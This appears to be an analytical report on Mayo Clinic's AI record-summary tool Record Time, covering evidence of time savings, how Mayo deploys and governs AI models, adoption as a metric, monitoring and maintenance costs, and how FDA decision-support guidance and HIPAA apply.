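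A survey can show that people like a tool without showing that it saves them time. In *User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings*, Schreier, Brandt and colleagues (2025) studied a search tool from Google and the EHR company MEDITECH at a 40-bed hospital in Wisconsin. Like Record Time, it can search PDFs and faxes. Of the 69 people who answered a question about its speed, 63 rated it faster than the old system, but nobody measured their time. In three months, staff made just over 4,000 searches, or about two per user per week. Even if each search saved five minutes, each user would save only about ten minutes a week.

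Timed tests and EHR logs can also disagree. Suppose a physician sees 20 patients a day, four of whom have long records, and a tool saves her five minutes on each of those four. A timed test on one of those records will show a saving of five minutes. The log averages the 20 minutes saved over all 20 patients, so it will show one minute per visit. If she spends half of the saved time reading more of the records, the log will show only 30 seconds, although her patients may be better off.

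Logs also miss some of the work. NYU's logs didn't capture how long clinicians waited for a summary, and no EHR log covers the time a physician spends with a paper file. A timed test can include work that a physician would skip in practice, because it makes every participant answer every question, while a physician with a full waiting room may stop reading after three minutes.

### Comparing these results with Mayo's five to 30 minutes

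The table shows average or typical times from the studies that measured them. The last row comes from *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, in which clinicians copied a fixed list of facts from records into a research database.

| Tool | Records | Task | Minutes without | Minutes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's 2021 software | Scanned outside records | Answer 22 questions | 12.8 | 10.5 |
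| Heart failure summaries | Hospital's own notes | Answer 19 questions | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| Scout | Duke's patient charts | Fill in a form | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Epic's summaries at NYU | Notes in the EHR | Review records for ordinary visits | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Bowel disease research tool | Notes in the EHR | Extract facts for research | 9.4 | 3.6 |

Only the research tool saved more than five minutes, the low end of Ryu's range. None of these tasks took as long as 13 minutes to begin with, so a saving of 30 minutes was impossible. The records were also shorter than many of Mayo's. The files in Stanford's 2021 test averaged 34 pages, while Mayo's staff expected 50 to 500 pages for its specialty patients.

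Stanford's software saved about four seconds per page. If that held for longer files, a physician would save five minutes on a file of about 75 pages and 30 minutes on one of about 440. Those lengths fit Mayo's range surprisingly well. But this estimate extrapolates from four files to records more than ten times as long, and physicians don't read a 440-page file at the same pace as a 34-page one.

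At Scout's rate of 37.6%, a physician would save 30 minutes, Ryu's upper figure, only on a record that takes 80 minutes to review without the tool. At the 18% from Stanford's test, the record would have to take nearly three hours. Few physicians have that long to prepare for one visit. Saving five minutes, Ryu's lower figure, requires only about 13 minutes of preparation at Scout's rate. That is plausible for a typical complicated patient, but a 30-minute saving is probably rare unless Record Time works far better than Scout.

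Of these studies, only Stanford's 2021 test and the breast surgery study measured accuracy on outside records in scans or PDFs. The others that measured accuracy mostly used text already in the EHR. A tool might save more time on scanned records, because they are so tedious to read by hand, or less, because staff have to correct more mistakes.

There is also some evidence for Ryu's other claim, that a well-organised record helps him find things he would have missed. *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which physicians wrote case summaries and care plans for complex patients. Those given summarised and visualised information did better work, while access to more notes alone didn't help. It isn't clear whether AI produced the summaries.

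If Mayo's nurses saved time at Scout's rate, their average of three hours per patient would fall to about 112 minutes, slightly better than the 120 minutes Mayo was hoping for in 2022. However, most of the physician assistants in Boston, who did almost the same job as Mayo's nurses, didn't think the AI saved them time.

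## How Mayo decides whether an AI tool is ready for use

Mayo doesn't publish a complete list of its AI models, according to ICT&health, and the public totals differ by hundreds. In July 2025, Becker's Hospital Review reported 97 algorithms in use. A year later, Callstrom told Duffy that Mayo had deployed around 150 models. In August 2026, after an interview with Gray, Becker's Hospital Review reported more than 500 "in various stages of deployment".

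The totals probably differ mainly because they include models at different stages. In 2025, Mayo had 97 algorithms in use and another 270 in development. If the 150 models from 2026 are the part of the 500 that staff already use, about 350 others were still in development or testing. The share in use would then have risen from 26% to about 30%, which is plausible for one year.

Duffy describes the 150 models as "deployed". ICT&health also counts models that Mayo is still testing or building, but it took the number from Duffy's interview with Callstrom, so her description is more reliable.

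People also disagree about what to count. In its essay for the Milken Institute, Mayo wrote that its clinicians had over 300 AI algorithms available, including more than 90 that used machine learning, or had learned patterns from data. The rest may follow rules that people wrote, such as an alert when a potassium result falls below a fixed level. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Mayo Clinic* gives a total of more than 200 projects, from early feasibility work to full use.

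### Development, testing and use

| Stage | What happens | Example at Mayo |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Engineers build the model, and no patient's care depends on it | A genetic model, built with Cerebras, to predict how patients with rheumatoid arthritis respond to treatment |
| Testing | Researchers check the model's output, often on old cases first and then on new patients | REDMOD, for early pancreatic cancer |
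| Use | Staff use the model in their ordinary work | StateViewer, which compares a patient's brain scan with thousands of earlier ones |

These stages can take years. StateViewer's developers took six years to get from concept to clinical use, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune. Mayo's neurologists now use it daily to look at the 20 past cases most similar to a new patient's.

It isn't always clear whether a tool is in testing or in use. Becker's listed Record Time among the 97 algorithms in use in 2025, but in August 2026 ICT&health described it as still in testing. They could both be right, because Mayo can let physicians use a tool while it keeps measuring the results. A count of deployed models also doesn't show how widely staff use each one, since a tool for three neurologists counts the same as a tool for every nurse in the hospital.

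### From a small test to a wide one

Callstrom told Duffy that Mayo's AI tools go through the same process as a clinical trial. Staff first test a tool on a small group of patients, with doctors overseeing it. They measure its performance, then extend the test to more patients. After a broad rollout, Mayo continues to monitor the tool.

A small test lets people check each result thoroughly. In 2022, Mayo's nurses took an average of three hours to read a patient's outside records. At that rate, checking 50 of Record Time's summaries against the full files would take 150 hours, while checking 5,000 would take 15,000 hours, or a year's work for seven to eight people.

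But 50 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If a tool leaves out a serious allergy in one summary out of 100, a test of 50 summaries has about a 60% chance of containing no such error. With 500 summaries, the chance is less than 1%. The wider test is therefore necessary, but it helps only if someone still compares enough of the summaries with the records to find the errors.

Clinical trials also usually define success in advance, and many have a comparison group. Duffy's account of Mayo's process mentions neither. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends specifying the evidence needed to expand a tool's use, then explicitly deciding whether to expand, revise or stop it. Without a set threshold, a team that likes its tool can find reasons to continue. Mayo may well set thresholds internally, and it did stop its generative AI assistant for outside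 records.

Not every model at Mayo necessarily goes through a clinical trial, according to ICT&health. Some may go through a study of old cases or another kind of evaluation instead. Gray also told Becker's that "many" models move through a research protocol, which is a weaker claim than Callstrom's. Not requiring a trial for every model seems reasonable, because a trial would be excessive for software that only sorts faxes by date. Callstrom's comparison probably describes the order of the steps better than the strength of the evidence. It isn't public whether Record Time went through a trial.

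### Who approves a tool

When a model goes through a research protocol, Mayo's IRB reviews the study, and Mayo can use the results to decide whether the model should advance. Eto alleges that people at Mayo bypassed this review for MAYA and other projects.

Gray told Becker's that Tripathi's AI implementation and adoption team helps determine whether the evidence is strong enough, whether Mayo can deploy the model safely, who will own it and how Mayo will monitor it. A tool needs an owner so that someone is responsible if it starts making mistakes after working well. Department chairs and Mayo's clinical practice leaders also take part. It isn't clear whether a chair can refuse a tool that Tripathi's team supports.

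Before he joined Mayo in 2025, Tripathi was the federal government's national coordinator for health IT and helped write the country's first regulation of AI in health care. He told The Minnesota Star Tribune that Mayo doesn't constrain the development of new tools but sets guardrails as they near completion. Every algorithm Mayo develops goes through a security and privacy review before deployment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mayo Clinic’s Healthy Model for AI Success* describes a similar preference for helping staff build tools over "heavy-handed governance".

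This approach makes it easy for a nurse or physician to try an idea, but a late review can find problems that are expensive to fix. If a record tool's developers never stored the link between each sentence and its source page, adding links just before launch might mean rebuilding much of the tool. By then, the team may also have spent years on the project and be reluctant to give it up.

Mayo has also had several advisory groups. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a board of specialists in medicine, data science, ethics and other fields who assess whether a technology is suitable for clinical use, including whether the intended users want it and whether it fits into their work. On a second board, patients and community members give their opinions on projects that staff present. A third group advises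 Mayo's leaders on policy and on risks to Mayo's reputation.

Stroud and colleagues, who work at Mayo, describe what these groups are for but don't describe any tool that the groups changed or stopped. They wrote before Tripathi arrived. His team's work seems to overlap with the specialist board's, and it's unclear how the two now divide it.

### Is adoption the best measure?

Callstrom told Duffy that physicians are often sceptical and don't have to use a new AI tool, so "the best measure of how well we're doing is the adoption rate". His opinion will soon carry more weight because he succeeds Gianrico Farrugia as Mayo's president and chief executive on 1 January 2027 (Vaidya, 2026, *Mayo Clinic taps AI, strategy leader as CEO*). He now leads Mayo's strategy department and its generative AI program.

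There is a good argument for his view. A busy physician who finds that Record Time wastes time will probably go back to the PDF. Software can log how often people use it, so nobody has to fill in a survey, and survey answers can be unreliable. At NYU, for instance, the survey about Epic's summaries was more favourable than the usage logs. Adoption also exposes problems that a controlled test can miss, such as a tool that takes too long to open during a real appointment.

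Low adoption is therefore a useful warning. But physicians can reject a tool only for the faults they notice, so high adoption is much weaker evidence that the tool is accurate.

For example, suppose one record tool includes 90% of the important facts and takes four minutes to use, while another includes 70% and takes one minute. Physicians can easily see the difference in time but would have to read the full records to see the difference in completeness. Most would probably choose the faster tool, so its popularity would reflect convenience rather than completeness. The 30% of important facts it leaves out could include a drug allergy.

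Physicians may also become less free to refuse. If Mayo schedules less preparation time because Record Time is supposed to save eleven minutes, a sceptical physician who still reads the whole file will fall behind. Adoption also can't show the quality of tools that staff don't choose individually. If every faxed referral in Arizona comes with an AI cover sheet, adoption is 100% whether the cover sheets are good or bad.

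The adoption rate also depends on how Mayo defines adoption. For example, if 600 of 1,000 physicians with access to a tool have tried it, 250 use it every week and 80 use it for most new patients, Mayo could report adoption as 60%, 25% or 8%.

Callstrom began the remark with "on the physician side", and he also said that Mayo measures each tool's performance before testing it more widely. So he may have meant that adoption shows whether physicians trust a tool that has already passed other tests. Adoption is a sensible measure of that trust, but a poor measure of whether the summaries are complete.

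### What else Mayo could measure

The Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit that works on digital health, recommends monitoring adoption alongside other measures, such as time saved, patients' outcomes and the override rate, which is how often clinicians reject or change the AI's output. For chart summaries, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends measuring how faithful they are to the source and whether they omit high-risk information. The table applies these ideas to Record Time.

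| Measure | How Mayo could collect it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use | Software logs | Physicians may like a tool that leaves things out |
| Override rate | Count the statements that physicians correct | A low rate may mean that nobody checks |
| Omitted allergies and stopped drugs | Read a random sample of files in full | Slow, and a small sample misses rare errors |
| Repeated tests | Count scans that patients had already had elsewhere | Some repeats are medically necessary |

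Reading a sample of files in full would be the most informative. At three hours a file, reading 100 files a month would take 300 hours, roughly the work of two full-time nurses. After a year, Mayo would have checked 1,200 summaries. If 60 of them left out an important allergy, Mayo could estimate the true rate at roughly 4% to 6%, precise enough to tell whether a new version is much better or worse.

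Repeated tests matter because they affect the patient directly. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* argues that hospitals should ask whether a model changes care measurably and safely, as well as whether it predicts accurately. If physicians using Record Time ordered fewer unnecessary repeat scans than similar physicians without it, that would be good evidence that the tool helps them find what is in the file.

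### Why maintenance costs so much

Diaz (2026) reported in *Mayo AI chief* on 31 August that Mayo's chief AI officer, probably Tripathi, has found the cost of maintaining clinical AI to be "far higher" than expected. Diaz links the cost to usage.

An AI tool can get worse even when nobody at the hospital changes it. This is called drift, and it happens when the data the tool receives, or its accuracy on those data, move away from what its developers tested. For example, another hospital might redesign its discharge summary and put the printing date where the visit date used to be. Record Time could then start misdating every patient's records from that hospital.

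To catch such problems, the Digital Medicine Society recommends checking a tool's inputs every day and setting up alerts for missing data. Hospitals should also compare the tool's performance with its original results, both overall and by patients' race, gender, age and language. They should also check generative AI for hallucinations. Someone then has to investigate each alert and fix the cause.

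*AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* adds recalibration to the list of upkeep tasks. If a model estimates patients' risk of a disease at 10% but 20% of them develop it, engineers adjust its scores to match the actual rate. A summary tool has no risk score to adjust, so its developers would rewrite the model's instructions and retest the summaries. They must also retest when a supplier replaces or withdraws the underlying model.

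Some costs grow with use because suppliers of language models generally charge by the amount of text. Duke typically paid $1.51 for Scout to search a patient's whole history. At that price, one task for each of the 1.3 million patients that Mayo treats in a year would cost about $2 million. Mayo could afford this, since Emerj reports that its operating income was $473 million in 2025. But physicians may ask several questions about each patient, and Record Time is only one of about 150 models. A high adoption rate, which Callstrom considers a sign of success, also raises the cost.

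Some costs, such as staffing, grow with the number of models. If each of the 150 models needed a quarter of one employee's time, Mayo would need about 38 people to look after them. If half of the roughly 350 others reached patients, it would need another 44.

Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it increased the cost of care by 20%. The figure was hypothetical, and Stanford's spending on language models for ChatEHR is tiny by comparison. But staff often cost more than the model. A hospital that needs to save money may be tempted to cut testing first, because physicians would immediately notice the loss of the tool itself but might not notice that testing had stopped.

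Some of this will presumably fall to Mayo's new chief information officer, Arun Kumar Bhaskara-Baba, who previously worked at Honeywell and Johnson & Johnson. *Mayo Clinic taps new CIO as academic medical center doubles down* (Hughes, 2026) reported his appointment in August as part of Mayo's effort to expand its use of AI.

### Does the FDA regulate a record summary?

Decision-support software does not legally count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Critics had complained that the 2022 version added conditions with no clear basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The new version keeps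 the overall framework and isn't legally binding.

Under the first condition, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings (ECGs). Record Time mostly handles text, and a radiologist's written report counts as medical information rather than an image. But outside medical records can include a faxed ECG. The software probably meets the condition if it copies a cardiologist's note that the patient has atrial fibrillation, but probably doesn't if its language model interprets the tracing itself.

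The software must also display, analyse or print medical information, which Record Time clearly does with discharge summaries and test results.

Under the third condition, the software must support a clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it. The FDA includes "patient data reports and summaries" among its examples. The specific cases are fairly modest, such as gathering care instructions for a patient's discharge papers, so the FDA may not have had in mind a language model summarising 500 pages. Software that only displays or prints medical information may not count as decision support, so searching and sorting by date are less of a regulatory concern than writing a summary.

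The last condition, that clinicians can themselves review the basis for the software's recommendations, seems the hardest for a summary to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe how they tested the software and show clinicians what information is missing or corrupted. For Record Time, this could be a notice that the software could not read pages 40 to 44. Links to source pages would also help clinicians check what the summary includes, though they wouldn't show what it leaves out.

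The FDA also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. It includes in this failing to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a physician might not ask about allergies because the summary mentions none.

The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to meet the last condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check it. A physician can usually take the time to open a source page for a patient seeking a third opinion, but not for an unconscious patient in an emergency room, even though such patients may need a record tool most.

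As Mayo and Scale AI have described it, Record Time probably falls outside the definition of a medical device, but a new feature could change that. For example, under the FDA's guidance, software that analyses a patient's information and raises an alarm about possible sepsis is a device.

### What HIPAA requires

HIPAA lets hospitals use records for treatment without asking the patient's permission, so Mayo generally doesn't need separate consent to run a patient's files through Record Time.

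If an outside company handles identifiable patient records for a hospital, HIPAA requires the two to sign a business associate agreement, which limits how the company may use the records and requires it to protect them. Any subcontractor that handles the records, including a language model's supplier, needs a similar agreement with the company. Scale AI's employees could therefore lawfully look at patients' records to maintain the tool, if their work requires it and the agreement allows it.

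Mayo can also usually study its own records to improve its care, but research generally requires either the patient's permission or a waiver from an IRB or a similar board. Counting Record Time's mistakes is probably quality improvement if Mayo does it to fix them, but it is probably research if Mayo designs the study to produce general knowledge about AI summaries.

HIPAA doesn't restrict the use of properly de-identified records. A hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 types of identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. De-identification is harder with outside medical records than with a database, because a patient's name may appear in a handwritten note in the margin or in the header of every fax.

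HIPAA also requires hospitals to protect electronic records from improper alteration, but a summary that leaves out an allergy doesn't alter the original record. A hospital could therefore follow HIPAA and still use a very inaccurate summary tool.

### Who is left to check the accuracy

Software outside the device definition doesn't have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after it goes on the market, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). As a result, the public can find out much less about it. The FDA has published the sensitivity and specificity of Anumana's amyloidosis algorithm, but there is no similar document for Record Time.

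Stroud and colleagues noted in 2024 that the FDA's plans might not cover new uses of large language models, which left hospitals to work out their own safeguards. They also mentioned Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health care, including through tools that support decisions about patients. Section 1557 could matter if Record Time summarised English records well but often missed facts in Spanish ones. It doesn't set a general standard for accuracy.

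Checking the tool is therefore mostly up to Mayo, Scale AI and the physicians who use it. Scale AI can test its software but also wants to sell it. Physicians can check statements that look suspicious, but rarely the whole file. Mayo is in the best position to compare many patients' summaries with their full records, and it can change or withdraw the tool if the results are bad.

Mayo has more money and expertise for testing AI tools than most hospitals. Government officials have worried that hospitals lack the resources to test AI properly, according to Scientific American. A small hospital that bought a similar tool might have to trust the vendor's figures.

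Mayo would be judging a tool it helped to build, under a chief executive who used to run its generative AI program. Even Halamka and Cerrato, writing for Mayo Clinic Platform, have asked whether hospitals are deploying AI without enough oversight, and they call for more safeguards. As one safeguard, independent clinicians could compare a random sample of Record Time's summaries with the original files and publish the number of serious errors and omissions.
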